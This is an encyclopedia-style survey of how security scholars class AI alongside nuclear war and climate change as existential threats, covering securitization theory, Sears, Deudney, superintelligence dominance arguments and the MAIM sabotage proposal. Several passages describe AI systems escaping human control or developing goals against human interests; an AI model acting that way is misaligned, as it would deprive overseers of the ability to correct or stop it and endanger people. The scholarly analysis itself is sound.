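# Artificial intelligence, nuclear war and climate change as existential threats in international security analysis

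## How security scholars came to study threats to all of humanity

International relations is the academic study of politics between states, and international security is the part of it that deals with war and survival. Security scholars have traditionally asked how a state can protect itself against other states. After the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, a few writers asked whether humanity could survive the weapons that states were building. Climate change entered the field's debates around the end of the Cold War. Artificial intelligence (AI) came later, and scholars still disagree about whether to class it with nuclear war and climate change.

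All three dangers come from human action, unlike an asteroid strike. People decide to build nuclear weapons, burn coal and train AI systems, so politics can in principle address the causes of these dangers as well as their effects.

### What security protects

Barry Buzan, a British scholar of international relations, describes security as the pursuit of freedom from threat, with survival as its "bottom line", in a passage quoted in *Security According to Buzan* (Stone, 2009). He also uses the word to mark out threats urgent and grave enough to warrant emergency action and exceptional measures. Security scholars call the thing that a policy is meant to protect its referent object. In military affairs this is the state, while in environmental affairs it may be an ecosystem or an endangered species, according to the LibreTexts textbook chapter *The Basics of Securitisation Theory*.

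National security takes the state as its referent object, the thing to be protected. The usual argument is that there is no authority above states and nobody is obliged to rescue them, so each must secure its own survival, largely with armed forces and alliances. The term "national security" is more recent than the practice. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) dates the shift from ministries of "war" to institutions of "national security" to around 1940, above all in the United States.

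A state can be safe from invasion while its citizens starve. For this reason, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) proposed an alternative idea of security, human security, in its *Human Development Report 1994*. The UNDP tied security to people rather than territories and to development rather than arms, and it counted hunger, disease and repression among the threats. The report's chapter on the idea, *New dimensions of human security*, opens with Albert Einstein's remark that humankind would need a new manner of thinking to survive atomic energy. It then calls for another such change, "from nuclear security to human security". The chapter treats the threat of worldwide nuclear devastation as a first test that humankind had survived, and turns to the daily lives of individuals.

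Neither idea deals much with humanity as a whole. To fill this gap, the political scientist Nathan Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, proposed a framework for security policy that takes humankind as its referent object. He thought that focusing on national security could even make matters worse. For example, a government that adds missiles to its arsenal may deter an attack and so become safer by its own measure, but it also adds to the stock of weapons that could destroy everyone, itself included. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, treats Sears's idea as an emerging framework within security studies and a rival to national security.

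Humankind is awkward to protect, however, because nobody represents it. Hobson and Corry point out that people have long fought over who counts as human, and that colonisers excluded those they called savages. Speaking of one humanity in danger can also hide how unequally people cause and suffer from extreme dangers. Hobson and Corry fear that in practice a "global security elite" would decide what the species needs and carry out its decisions through the existing hierarchy of states. Humankind may still have a common interest in surviving, but a claim to act for it needs the same scrutiny as a claim to act for the nation.

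### Threats, risks and emergencies

In ordinary security language, an existential threat is a danger to the survival of whatever is being protected (the "referent object"), so an invasion may be an existential threat to a small state. An existential threat to humanity is a danger that could cause anything from the collapse of civilisation, after which survivors might rebuild, to human extinction. Two people who disagree about whether climate change "is existential" may have different ends of this range in mind.

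"Threat" and "risk" also mean different things, though many writers use them interchangeably. In Hobson and Corry's account, a threat is direct and looming, whereas a risk can be uncertain and distant. Corry (2012) had already drawn a sharper distinction in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, connecting threats with the direct causes of harm and risks with the conditions that make harm possible. A hostile fleet off the coast is a threat, while an early-warning system that occasionally mistakes a flock of birds for missiles is a risk, since it hurts nobody until several other things go wrong. A government meets a threat with defence, perhaps within hours, and a risk with precautions that may have to last for decades. Corry called presenting an issue as a risk "riskification", and argued that this better described much of what scholars had seen as the treatment of climate change as a security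 threat.

The distinction between threats and risks matters because if officials treat every condition that could lead to catastrophe as an imminent attack, their emergency powers have no natural limit. Hobson and Corry see this happening in the "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a 2019 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose reasoning they think leads to planetary surveillance and pre-emptive policing. AI can be either a threat or a risk. A rival army's AI-guided weapons look like a threat, whereas the spread of training methods that might one day produce an uncontrollable system looks like a risk.

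In 1995 the Danish scholar Ole Wæver argued that an issue becomes a security issue when somebody succeeds in presenting it as one. In 1998 he, Buzan and Jaap de Wilde, known as the Copenhagen School, developed this argument into a full theory. They used the term securitization to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures against it.

Terrorism is the standard example of securitization. In most countries road accidents kill far more people than terrorists do, and governments deal with them through speed limits and seat-belt laws. After a bombing, though, a president may tell the country that its survival is at stake. The president is the securitizing actor, the nation is the referent object, and the legislators and voters are the audience. The president's claim is only an attempt to securitize terrorism, which succeeds if the audience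 accepts it and allows detention without trial, or a war.

Securitization theory concerns persuasion, and a securitized danger may be real, exaggerated or invented. Other scholars also want to ask whether the danger is real. E-International Relations' *Climate Change, Environmental Security Studies and the Morality of Climate Security* uses the security scholar Rita Floyd's idea of an objective existential threat, one that endangers survival whether or not anyone has noticed it. Both ideas are necessary for what follows, because someone can believe a danger is real and still think it a mistake to securitize it. Buzan and Wæver later added the term macrosecuritization for attempts to securitize dangers on a scale larger than a single state, such as humanity as a whole.

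### The bomb

Philosophers wrote about humanity destroying itself before it had weapons that could do so. Albert Camus wrote of "collective suicide" in an editorial published two days after Hiroshima, and Jean-Paul Sartre took up the theme that October. Bousquet (2024), in *Nuclear existentialism*, notes that extinction became conceivable in practice only with the hydrogen bomb, which multiplied explosive power about a thousandfold, and the large matching arsenals of the mid-1960s.

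The hydrogen bomb also prompted the first sustained body of political thought on threats to all of humanity. In *Reclaiming nuclear politics*, van Munster and Sylvest (2014) apply their own label, "nuclear realists", to four people writing between about 1952 and 1963: the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, the American critic of technology Lewis Mumford, the German philosopher Günther Anders and John Herz, a German-born political scientist in the United States. None of the four used the label, and they didn't form a school, but all believed that modern liberal society could escape collective suicide only by rethinking its foundations.

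They began with how the new weapon changed war. States had always fought, or threatened to fight, to get something. Russell held that in a war with hydrogen bombs "there can be no victor", and Anders argued more abstractly that the means now destroyed the end it was supposed to serve. Diplomacy suffered too, because it had relied on the possibility of war. Russell thought diplomats were left with only bluff and blackmail, which favoured whichever side seemed readier to exterminate everyone.

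Most strategists of the time argued that deterrence, preventing attack by threatening retaliation, would keep the peace. Herz and Russell conceded in the late 1950s that it had worked so far, but did not trust it to keep working. Herz worried about lunatics, misread signals, trigger-happy officials and the endless second-guessing of intentions. He had coined the term security dilemma for a situation in which one state's steps to protect itself make others less secure and provoke a response, and he thought this dilemma was most dangerous between two suspicious nuclear powers. Russell compared the superpowers to two drivers in a game of chicken who race towards each other, each waiting for the other to swerve. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the American military, borrowed the comparison. In van Munster and Sylvest's reading, Kahn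 used it to argue for blind, automatic resolve, whereas Russell had meant to show that the game was absurd.

The best-known statement of this outlook is *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which eleven scientists and thinkers signed and which led to the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs. The signatories plainly changed the referent object by asking readers to think of themselves "only as members of a biological species". They feared fallout, because an American test at Bikini Atoll had contaminated Japanese fishermen with radioactive dust and nobody knew how far the dust of many bombs might travel. They wrote that the loss of everyone in London, New York and Moscow would be one of the "minor disasters", because the world might recover from it within a few centuries. They reported that experts thought extinction was possible, but that none called it certain. Nuclear winter,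 the global cooling and crop failure that soot from burning cities would cause, entered the scientific debate only in the 1980s.

The nuclear realists were clearer about the danger than about the remedy. Russell wanted a world government with a monopoly of force. Herz hoped that people would gradually come to see humankind as one group facing a common danger, and he thought it premature to design institutions before they did. He also anticipated part of Hobson and Corry's objection by warning that people could exploit the language of universal interests to serve the interests of a particular group. Russell's own record supports this warning, since in the late 1940s, before the hydrogen bomb, he had argued that the United States should use its atomic weapons to threaten the Soviet Union into submission. Van Munster and Sylvest judge that the four realists had little direct political influence,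 and the study of nuclear strategy developed mainly in the research centres that the four distrusted.

### The climate

The nuclear realists had later come to worry about environmental decline, but climate change entered the mainstream of security studies only with the end of the Cold War. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published its first report in 1990, just as scholars were arguing that security should cover economic, social and environmental matters as well as military ones. In Hobson and Corry's account, Wæver criticised those who wanted to extend the word "security" to the environment or poverty without asking how its tendency to divide "us" from "them" would affect those subjects.

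The United Nations Security Council debated climate change in 2007 and 2011, and a 2008 European Union report called it a "threat multiplier", something that worsens existing tensions. Most of this official work still treated the state, with its territory, bases and borders, as the referent object, the thing to be protected. The claim that climate change endangers humankind is stronger and often depends on indirect effects. The 2022 E-International Relations article *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations* considers the objection that the effects are uneven and that technology will help people adapt. It replies that climate change could contribute to nuclear war, an outcome of low probability and enormous harm, because failing food supplies could aggravate conflicts until one of them escalated.

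### Existential risk and artificial intelligence

Concern about AI as an existential threat came to security studies largely from outside the field. In 2002 Bostrom published an essay on what he called existential risks. He later defined them as risks of the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or of the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. His definition only partly overlaps with Sears's. Sears's includes a collapse from which people recover after some centuries, which Bostrom's excludes, while Bostrom's includes a future in which humanity survives but can never develop further, even if civilisation never falls.

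Research centres followed at Oxford in 2005 and at Cambridge in 2012, funded by wealthy individuals and foundations. The new field, existential risk studies, drew mainly on philosophy and probability assessment and had little contact with people who study states and wars. The 2022 E-International Relations article still describes the two communities as "fundamentally disjointed", and Sears mattered because he tried to join them. Politicians were also starting to use the vocabulary. In 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met leaders of the AI industry to discuss existential risks.

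Much of the argument about AI concerns systems more capable than those that first prompted it, and three terms recur. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as highly competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across nearly all strategically important domains. Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Because the first two terms describe only what a system can do, a government could in principle have AGI and keep it under control. None of the three requires a machine to be conscious, although popular accounts often conflate these ideas.

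The 2022 article contains two different accounts of how AI could bring disaster. In one, the United States and China race each other, trust erodes, and hostile powers use AI in ways that wreck the systems societies depend on. In the other, an autonomous AI develops preferences that diverge from human interests, which could lead to extinction. States are the source of the danger in the first account and among its victims in the second, though their rivalry may have hastened it.

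Security scholars have since arrived at four views of AI. Some, including Sears, see advanced AI as a threat to humanity, alongside nuclear war and climate change. Others think it could let one state overpower the rest. A third group thinks AI matters mainly because it could make nuclear war more likely, for instance by weakening a state's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Sceptics argue that AI should not be counted among threats to humanity. These groups disagree about how good the evidence is for each danger, what capabilities would make a state a source of such a threat, and whether treating AI as a security emergency would help.

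## The view that AI belongs with nuclear war and climate change

Nathan Sears made the most direct case for treating AI, nuclear war and climate change as one kind of danger. He died in March 2023, according to *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had just finished his doctorate and had not turned it into a book, so his argument is spread across two articles from 2020, a thesis and some shorter papers. In *Existential Security* he defined the threats and argued that security policy should deal with them. In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* (2020) he tried to show why states cannot deal with them in the usual way.

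### Defining threats by their worst outcome

Sears defines an anthropogenic existential threat as one of human origin that could lead to anything from collapse to extinction. The definition sets no minimum probability, so it includes a danger with a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilisation as well as one with a one-in-ten chance.

Sears counts a threat as existential if it could cause either human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Including collapse matters most for climate change, because someone who doubts that warming could kill every human being may still think that failed harvests, mass migration and war could together bring down civilisation. An AI system would not have to kill everyone to qualify either.

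Sears thought that the range of existential threats was growing. *Nathan Sears* (2023), a tribute by Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who knew him, lists nuclear and biological weapons, climate change, and emerging technologies such as AGI. The list therefore extends beyond nuclear war, climate change and AI to include engineered pandemics.

Sears then had to explain why these dangers are a matter for security policy rather than something governments could leave to environment ministries and technical regulators. He argued that security means protecting something, whatever it is, from threats to its survival. In a line that Hobson and Corry quote, he wrote that this logic is "unchanged by variation in its empirical content". He used the Copenhagen School's theory of securitization, but with humankind instead of the state as the thing to be protected. In Hobson and Corry's reading, he hoped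 this would give the dangers more weight and urgency in political decisions.

He compared his proposal with human security and national security by asking whom each protects, on what scale, from which threats and by what means. His harshest criticism, that national security can make threats to humanity worse, applies to AI as well as to missiles. Suppose two governments each expect the other to field a more capable military AI within a year. An extra month of safety testing would give the rival a month's lead, so both cut testing short and come to depend on systems they don't understand well. Each has acted sensibly by the standard of national security, but together they have raised the chance of a disaster neither wants. Climate change poses the same problem more slowly, because a government that cares chiefly about its power relative to others has a reason to keep burning cheap coal as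 long as they do.

An AI-generated summary of Sears's article lists mutual restraint and resilience among the means of existential security, and states and global institutions among its providers. On that account, Sears wanted states to restrain themselves jointly and plan for future generations, and did not want to abolish them.

### From destructive power to the limits of self-help

Behind Sears's other 2020 article is a more ambitious theory. Sears based it on historical security materialism, an approach that the American political scientist Daniel Deudney had set out in 2000. The name echoes Karl Marx's historical materialism, in which the way a society produces things shapes its politics and ideas, until production outgrows them and a "contradiction" opens up. Historical security materialism puts destruction where Marx had put production. Sears's version has four layers:

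| Term | Meaning | Present-day content |
|---|---|---|
| Forces of destruction | What people are materially able to destroy | Human-made existential threats |
| Modes of protection | How people try to keep themselves safe | War, military force, the balance of power |
| Political superstructure | Who does the protecting, and under what authority | Nation-states with no authority above them |
| Security ideologies | Beliefs about what security requires | National security, self-help, power politics |

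The forces of destruction determine whether the other layers still work. For centuries, for example, thick stone castle walls protected local lords. Once kings had cannon that could break those walls, a lord needed a larger power to protect him, and a political order of many small strongholds lost much of its purpose.

Sears argued that human-made existential threats are a change of this kind, a material "revolution" in international politics. Armies and alliances make sense when the harm falls mainly on the loser, but a large nuclear war or a collapsing climate would also harm the winner and countries that took no part. Sears called this survival interdependence, meaning that states survive these threats together or not at all. If so, self-help, the doctrine that each state must rely on its own strength, cannot ensure the survival that is supposed to justify it.

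This fits the upper end of his definition, where everyone dies and no government has saved its people, better than the lower end, where civilisation collapses but many people survive. In a collapse, some places would probably fare much better than others, so a remote country with a food surplus would have good reason to prepare on its own.

Sears also concluded only that existential threats call into question "the centrality of national security", a narrower claim than the talk of revolution suggests. He could accept that a country with an aggressive neighbour still needs an army while denying that the army protects anyone from the worst dangers.

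Many scholars of nuclear strategy agree with Sears that a nuclear war would be suicidal but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that states with secure arsenals will not attack each other if an attack means self-destruction, so self-help keeps the peace better than ever. Kenneth Waltz, one of the most influential theorists of international relations, argued along similar lines. Sears (2021) assigned one of Waltz's essays on nuclear weapons as required reading in *Topics in International Politics II, Great Power Politics*, a course outline for students in Toronto.

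Waltz's argument depends on having an opponent who can be deterred, so it doesn't apply to a drought. A government could threaten a rival that was training a dangerous AI system, but the threat would have no effect on a system that had already escaped human control. So if climate change and AI belong with nuclear war, Sears's case becomes stronger, because the best defence of self-help covers only one of the three dangers.

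### Where Sears places AI

In the abstracts of his two 2020 articles, Sears wrote about a growing spectrum of threats without naming AI. However, in a paper on which great powers could destroy humanity, he assessed eight leading states against nuclear war, climate change and AI. In his thesis, he studied AI since 2014 alongside the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1940s attempt to put atomic energy under international control.

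Sears's reasons for including AI are harder to find, and the best clue is the 2021 course. He taught nuclear weapons in a separate session and covered climate change and AI together in the last one, under concepts that included "Technological Loss-of-Control" and Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing coloured balls from an urn without being able to put them back. A black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Sears's recommended reading included *Technology Roulette*, a 2018 report by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, about the danger of losing control as militaries compete for technological superiority. It also included an article by the political scientist Michael Horowitz on AI and the balance of power, so the course also presented AI as an instrument of national rivalry.

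These readings suggest that Sears saw AI as the latest case of a general pattern, in which people make something powerful before they know how to control it. He extended this pattern to other civilisations in a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why there is no sign of intelligent life elsewhere if such life is likely to exist. He proposed that civilisations acquire the means to destroy themselves before they build political structures that would prevent this. His proposal would explain the lack of signs, but so would several other ideas, such as intelligent life being extremely rare, so the lack of signs gives the pattern little support.

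When he died, he was planning a paper on AI whose title named two scenarios, "Superintelligence" and "Doomsday Machine", as Belfield recalls. The first suggests loss of control over AI. The second presumably concerned AI in charge of weapons, since a doomsday machine in the Cold War meant a device that would automatically destroy everyone in response to an attack.

Sears makes a weaker case for AI as an existential threat than for nuclear war or climate change. He could point to existing arsenals for nuclear war and to a process already under way for climate change. For AI, he seems to have relied largely on the expectation that a powerful technology will advance faster than political control over it, which is a reason for concern about many technologies, not just AI.

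### Deudney and the vulnerable planet

Deudney, whose approach Sears had borrowed, reached a similar position from nuclear weapons and the physical limits of the Earth. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* sorts responses to the bomb into repair, reform and revolution. Repairers regard the bomb as one more weapon, which states can manage with better strategy. Reformers rely on deterrence and use arms control to make it more stable. Revolutionists hold that the bomb has changed the human relationship with nature so much that survival requires an equally large change in political order, above all in the role of the state. Deudney presents his chapter as a summary of the revolutionists' ideas, though he clearly favours them. In his scheme, Waltz is a reformer and Sears is a revolutionist.

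Deudney calls the human situation planetary because increasingly powerful technologies now operate in a space that does not grow. Distance protects people less than it used to, so they are more vulnerable to one another. Ballistic missiles, for example, can reach any point on Earth in less than an hour.

Deudney also describes a physical connection between nuclear war and the climate. During the Cold War the American military funded a great expansion of the Earth sciences, partly to track radioactive fallout and partly to learn how to fight in the oceans, the atmosphere and space. Scientists in these fields realised in the 1970s that the combustion products of many nuclear explosions could destroy much of the ozone layer, and the discovery of nuclear winter followed in the 1980s. A country that launched a large attack might therefore ruin its own harvests even if nobody fired back, which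 Deudney calls "Self Assured Destruction". Because a nuclear war would also be a climate disaster, the two dangers are linked physically as well as by their severity, whereas no comparable physical process ties AI to either of them.

Deudney links AI only loosely to nuclear war and climate change. In *Turbo Change*, Deudney (2018) wrote that accelerating technology was disrupting human affairs in the domains of violence, the environment and information, and that institutions were adjusting too slowly. These domains correspond roughly to nuclear war, climate change and AI, but information covers much more than AI. He lists climate change, an unstable world economy and pandemics as the major problems that have emerged alongside the nuclear ones.

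His account of arms races fits AI better. He argues that ever since governments and companies set up large organisations for invention, rival states have been trapped in a race for ever more powerful technology that they can neither leave nor properly control. Nobody can foresee where it leads, and each arms control agreement starts to become outdated as soon as the parties sign it. A treaty on AI would have the same problem, probably to a greater degree, because developers can change software faster than states can replace missiles.

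Sears and Deudney both argue that technology's destructive power requires politics to change, but they differ over the remedy. Sears wanted to use the language of security and survival to persuade governments, especially the great powers, to act. Deudney draws on more ordinary models, suggesting that the world's nuclear forces be treated as towns treat dangerous buildings, with something like zoning rules, building codes and safety standards. In Corry's terms, this is closer to managing a risk than to fighting off a threat.

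Deudney also worries more about liberty. Some revolutionists want a world government, while others fear it would become a despotism that nobody could check. Deudney thinks maintaining nuclear arsenals has already made states more secretive and less accountable to their citizens.

States banned nuclear weapons from Antarctica, the seabed and orbit, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated deep cuts as the Cold War ended, although much of this restraint has broken down since about 2000. These governments were still pursuing national security when they agreed to the limits. Their record supports Sears's claim that a national outlook *can* make existential threats worse, but it is evidence against the idea that it always does.

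### How public statements group the dangers

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of prominent people. They wanted the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", as quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. The statement does not mention climate change, but "such as" introduces examples rather than a full list, so the omission is little evidence of what the signatories believed. However, they were writing about extinction, and it is harder to see how warming alone would kill everyone than how a war or an engineered disease might. Climate change fits more easily under Sears's definition, which also covers collapse. The signatories did not claim that AI was as dangerous as nuclear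 war, and they could not argue for the comparison in a single sentence.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine that veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, includes climate change among the threats it considers. Every year its experts set the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. In early 2026 they set it to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever. In *Doomsday Clock*, Shapira interviews Daniel Holz, a professor who took part in the decision. The interview includes a statement by Alexandra Bell, who heads the Bulletin, in which she names nuclear weapons, climate change and disruptive technologies. Her list, which is not necessarily a ranking, includes AI only as one of several disruptive technologies.

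The Doomsday Clock groups the dangers more closely than the 2023 statement does, because it represents them all with a single time. This also exposes a weakness of grouping them, since readers can't tell from that time how much of a move toward midnight is due to AI, or whether progress on one danger has hidden a setback on another.

Other writers group the dangers by the kind of solution they need. Michael Bess, a historian at Vanderbilt University, names climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI because he thinks that only planet-level strategies can deal with them. He includes both natural and engineered pandemics, although Sears's requirement of human origin would exclude the natural ones. Rickli and Vllasi (2025), in *The Weaponization of Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on Global Risk*, agree with Sears that security frameworks centred on the state are inadequate for emerging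 technologies. But they look to NATO, an alliance of states, for part of the response, even though Sears thought such institutions were failing.

### One outcome, several causes

Nuclear war, climate change and AI could all lead to existential catastrophe, but in very different ways. A nuclear war would follow from a few leaders' decisions to use weapons designed to destroy. Climate change is a side effect of billions of people heating their homes, travelling and eating. An AI disaster might come from a system that its makers meant to be useful. The remedies also differ, since a disarmament treaty does not cut emissions and solar panels do not reduce the risk from AI. A critic could say that "existential threat" is as broad a category as "things that can kill a person", which covers heart disease, murder and icy roads and is not much help to a cardiologist or a detective.

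The reply, which follows from Sears's view that the logic of security is the same whatever the threat, is that existential threats are grouped by what must be protected, however the harm occurs. National security already covers invasion, blockade, sabotage and foreign-backed coups, which have different causes and call for different defences, yet hardly anyone concludes that it is an empty idea. It gives a government a reason to compare these dangers and decide how much to spend on each.

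This reply works better for states than for humankind. A government is responsible for its state and has a budget and officials who can compare an invasion with a blockade, but no office does this for humanity. For now, the category of threats to humanity mainly supports the case for building institutions that could use it, and it offers little guidance on what they should do about AI in particular.

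Defenders of the category can also point out that the three threats have partly similar causes. In each case, some people gain from an activity whose worst harms would fall on everyone, and no authority above the states can make them stop. A careful country cannot protect itself from a careless one. This is clearly true of greenhouse gases, which mix in the atmosphere wherever they are emitted, and it is true of AI if humans could lose control of a system, because that system might not stay in the country that built it.

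Grouping the dangers by cause can produce a different set. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter, links its two subjects on the grounds that people are entangled with the natural and technological processes they try to change, and that these processes change people in turn. This description fits warming and AI well, but it fits nuclear missiles less well because they stay in their silos until somebody launches them.

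Treating survival as the common goal is also problematic. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, questions the assumption that survival is a self-evident goal for nuclear politics and international relations. She points out that survival in the thermonuclear age has come to rest on the threat of total annihilation. A general who wants a larger deterrent and a campaigner who wants to abolish it can both say they are protecting humankind, so that goal does not settle which of them is right.

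In reflections he shared with Belfield in 2020, Sears admitted that his work was "guilty of papering-over difference" in order to create a single humanity. He thought that different communities might put different threats first and imagine different ways of meeting them. Indigenous peoples who have faced genocide, for instance, may not think of the end of their world as being in the future.

Even if the category is sound, AI belongs in it only if it could endanger humankind. Losing control of AI would meet that condition. If AI's main effect were instead to let one state overpower the rest, civilisation could continue under the winner, and it would be the other states that needed protection.

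## The view that AI threatens states by giving one of them dominance

This view starts from rivalry between states, above all between the United States and China. Its proponents fear that the first state to build superintelligence could dictate terms to all the others. The referent object is the state that comes second. Humanity is in danger too, because the contest could lead to nuclear war or to an AI system that nobody controls.

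Some have concluded that their own side must win the race. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence would give those who have it "complete dominance over those who don't". Later that year a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) cite both as examples of the case for racing and try to refute it from its own assumptions.

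### From faster research to a disarmed rival

The dominance argument is a chain of four claims: AI speeds up AI research, one state pulls ahead, its lead lets it neutralise its rivals' nuclear weapons, and the rivals act before that happens.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) illustrate how AI could speed up AI research. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. This could happen only if AI systems did the research without people and the gains did not level off quickly.

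Fast progress puts one state ahead only if the others can't match it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive military advantage would require a sudden leap in capability, because gradual progress would give rivals time to build their own systems or to interfere. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that reaching artificial superintelligence (ASI) a week before China would not by itself make the United States dominant. Dominance depends on the size of the lead and how long it lasts, so a state whose models are repeatedly stolen may never have much of a lead.

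A state would then have to turn its lead in AI into a lead in weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for example, wreck a rival's power grid and other infrastructure with a cyberweapon, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear missiles. If the state had a "strategic monopoly", its rival could no longer retaliate. To gain one, the state might use AI to find submarines in a "transparent" ocean, locate every mobile launcher, or shoot down whatever missiles survived its attack. It would have to eliminate nearly every warhead, because a handful could still destroy several cities.

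Rivals of a state that leads in AI might attack it before they lose the chance. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But to act in time, a government must notice the lead, believe that it is deadly, have a way to stop it, and think an attack less dangerous than waiting.

These conditions are hard to satisfy together. Other states may not notice a leap fast enough to give one state dominance, and progress slow enough for all of them to follow may never produce a decisive lead. Delaney thinks a period of months to years would probably give China both time and reason to respond. The argument is strongest at this intermediate pace.

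### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They propose "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Under MAIM, any state that tried to gain a monopoly through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

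From China's perspective, an American project to build superintelligence is a threat whether or not the Americans can control the result. Losing control would endanger China along with everyone else, while keeping it would let the United States dominate China. China therefore has a reason to stop the project however likely it thinks a loss of control is, and the United States would have the same reason if China were ahead.

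Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of possible attacks of increasing severity. A state would begin by spying on AI developers' messages and phones. It could then use insiders or hackers to corrupt the training data, so that the finished system performed poorly. They compare this sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. The state could escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then to missile strikes on the data centre itself, and finally to wider hostilities. They think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary.

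They also claim that MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because sabotaging a large AI project is easier than protecting it. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. They reject a voluntary halt to AI development because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify compliance. They also reject a new Manhattan Project, because satellites would detect it and China would not wait for it to succeed.

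Much of their advice for keeping MAIM stable comes from the Cold War. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, so that neither could shelter from retaliation. By analogy, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. They also want states to build them far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. Each side should know in advance how a conflict would escalate, so that it does not mistake a cyberattack for the start of a war. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from a data centre running ordinary consumer services. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this standoff to give states time for verification and negotiation, and do not mean it to last for decades.

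The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it never has to act if deterrence works. Under MAIM, a state has to disable its rival's project before it succeeds, so the state must decide when the project has gone too far. Sabotage can also go undetected. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage, since training runs often go wrong anyway and a covert attack might cause little diplomatic trouble. But a government that blames a failed training run on a software bug has not learned that its rival is willing to attack, and will probably try again.

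Delaney tests the proposal by splitting it into three claims, assuming for simplicity that the United States is in the lead. The claims are that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone got superintelligence, that it would therefore attack American AI projects, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He collects objections to each.

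One objection is that China might not see the lead coming, because Chinese intelligence could know exactly what an American company was building without understanding why it mattered. The project would be difficult to hide. Katzke and Futerman note that a rival could monitor its energy use, supply chains and researchers, and that even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. But Delaney reports that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence.

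Another objection is that sabotage might not work, because the United States could move its AI development into hardened underground sites or spread it across many locations. Delaney replies that computing power is currently concentrated in places that are easy to attack, and that China could catch up while it was being moved. China could also claim to have planted hidden flaws in American models, which might make the US military afraid to use them. The first item on Delaney's list of possible attacks is a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere, which could damage electronics across the United States and set AI development back by years. But a Chinese leader would be least willing to order the attacks that are most certain to work.

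The red line is also unclear, because AI development has no moment as recognisable as a nuclear strike. The United States could enlarge its data centres and training runs gradually, never giving China an obvious occasion to intervene. Delaney answers that an unclear line can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and that uncertainty makes it more careful. China could also show where its line was by starting with small attacks and leaving time to negotiate, but this would work only if Washington recognised the attacks and understood that they were limited.

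Delaney puts the chance that China would expect to lose its power at about 70%. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if it attacked, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The whole sequence therefore has a chance of about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but they also imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down, which is a danger in the proposal.

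### The dangers of racing

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the United States should avoid provoking a race because a rival could overtake the United States, the race could cause a war, and humanity could lose control of AI.

Rendall and colleagues only briefly discuss the risk of being overtaken. They argue that at most one side can win, and that nothing guarantees it will be the United States. Racing might also push China into a contest it had not chosen. They read the evidence as showing that China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first, and that American companies and commentators have done most to promote the idea that it is.

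Rendall and colleagues are more cautious about predicting war than Hendrycks and colleagues. They doubt that leaders would attack a nuclear-armed country over research that looked harmless and that many of them would dismiss as science fiction. An attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. An AI race could also lead to war indirectly. Governments might hand more military decisions, perhaps even nuclear ones, to machines. They would also find it harder to judge who was stronger, since they cannot count AI capability as they count missiles. Taiwan also produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States might fight over the island anyway.

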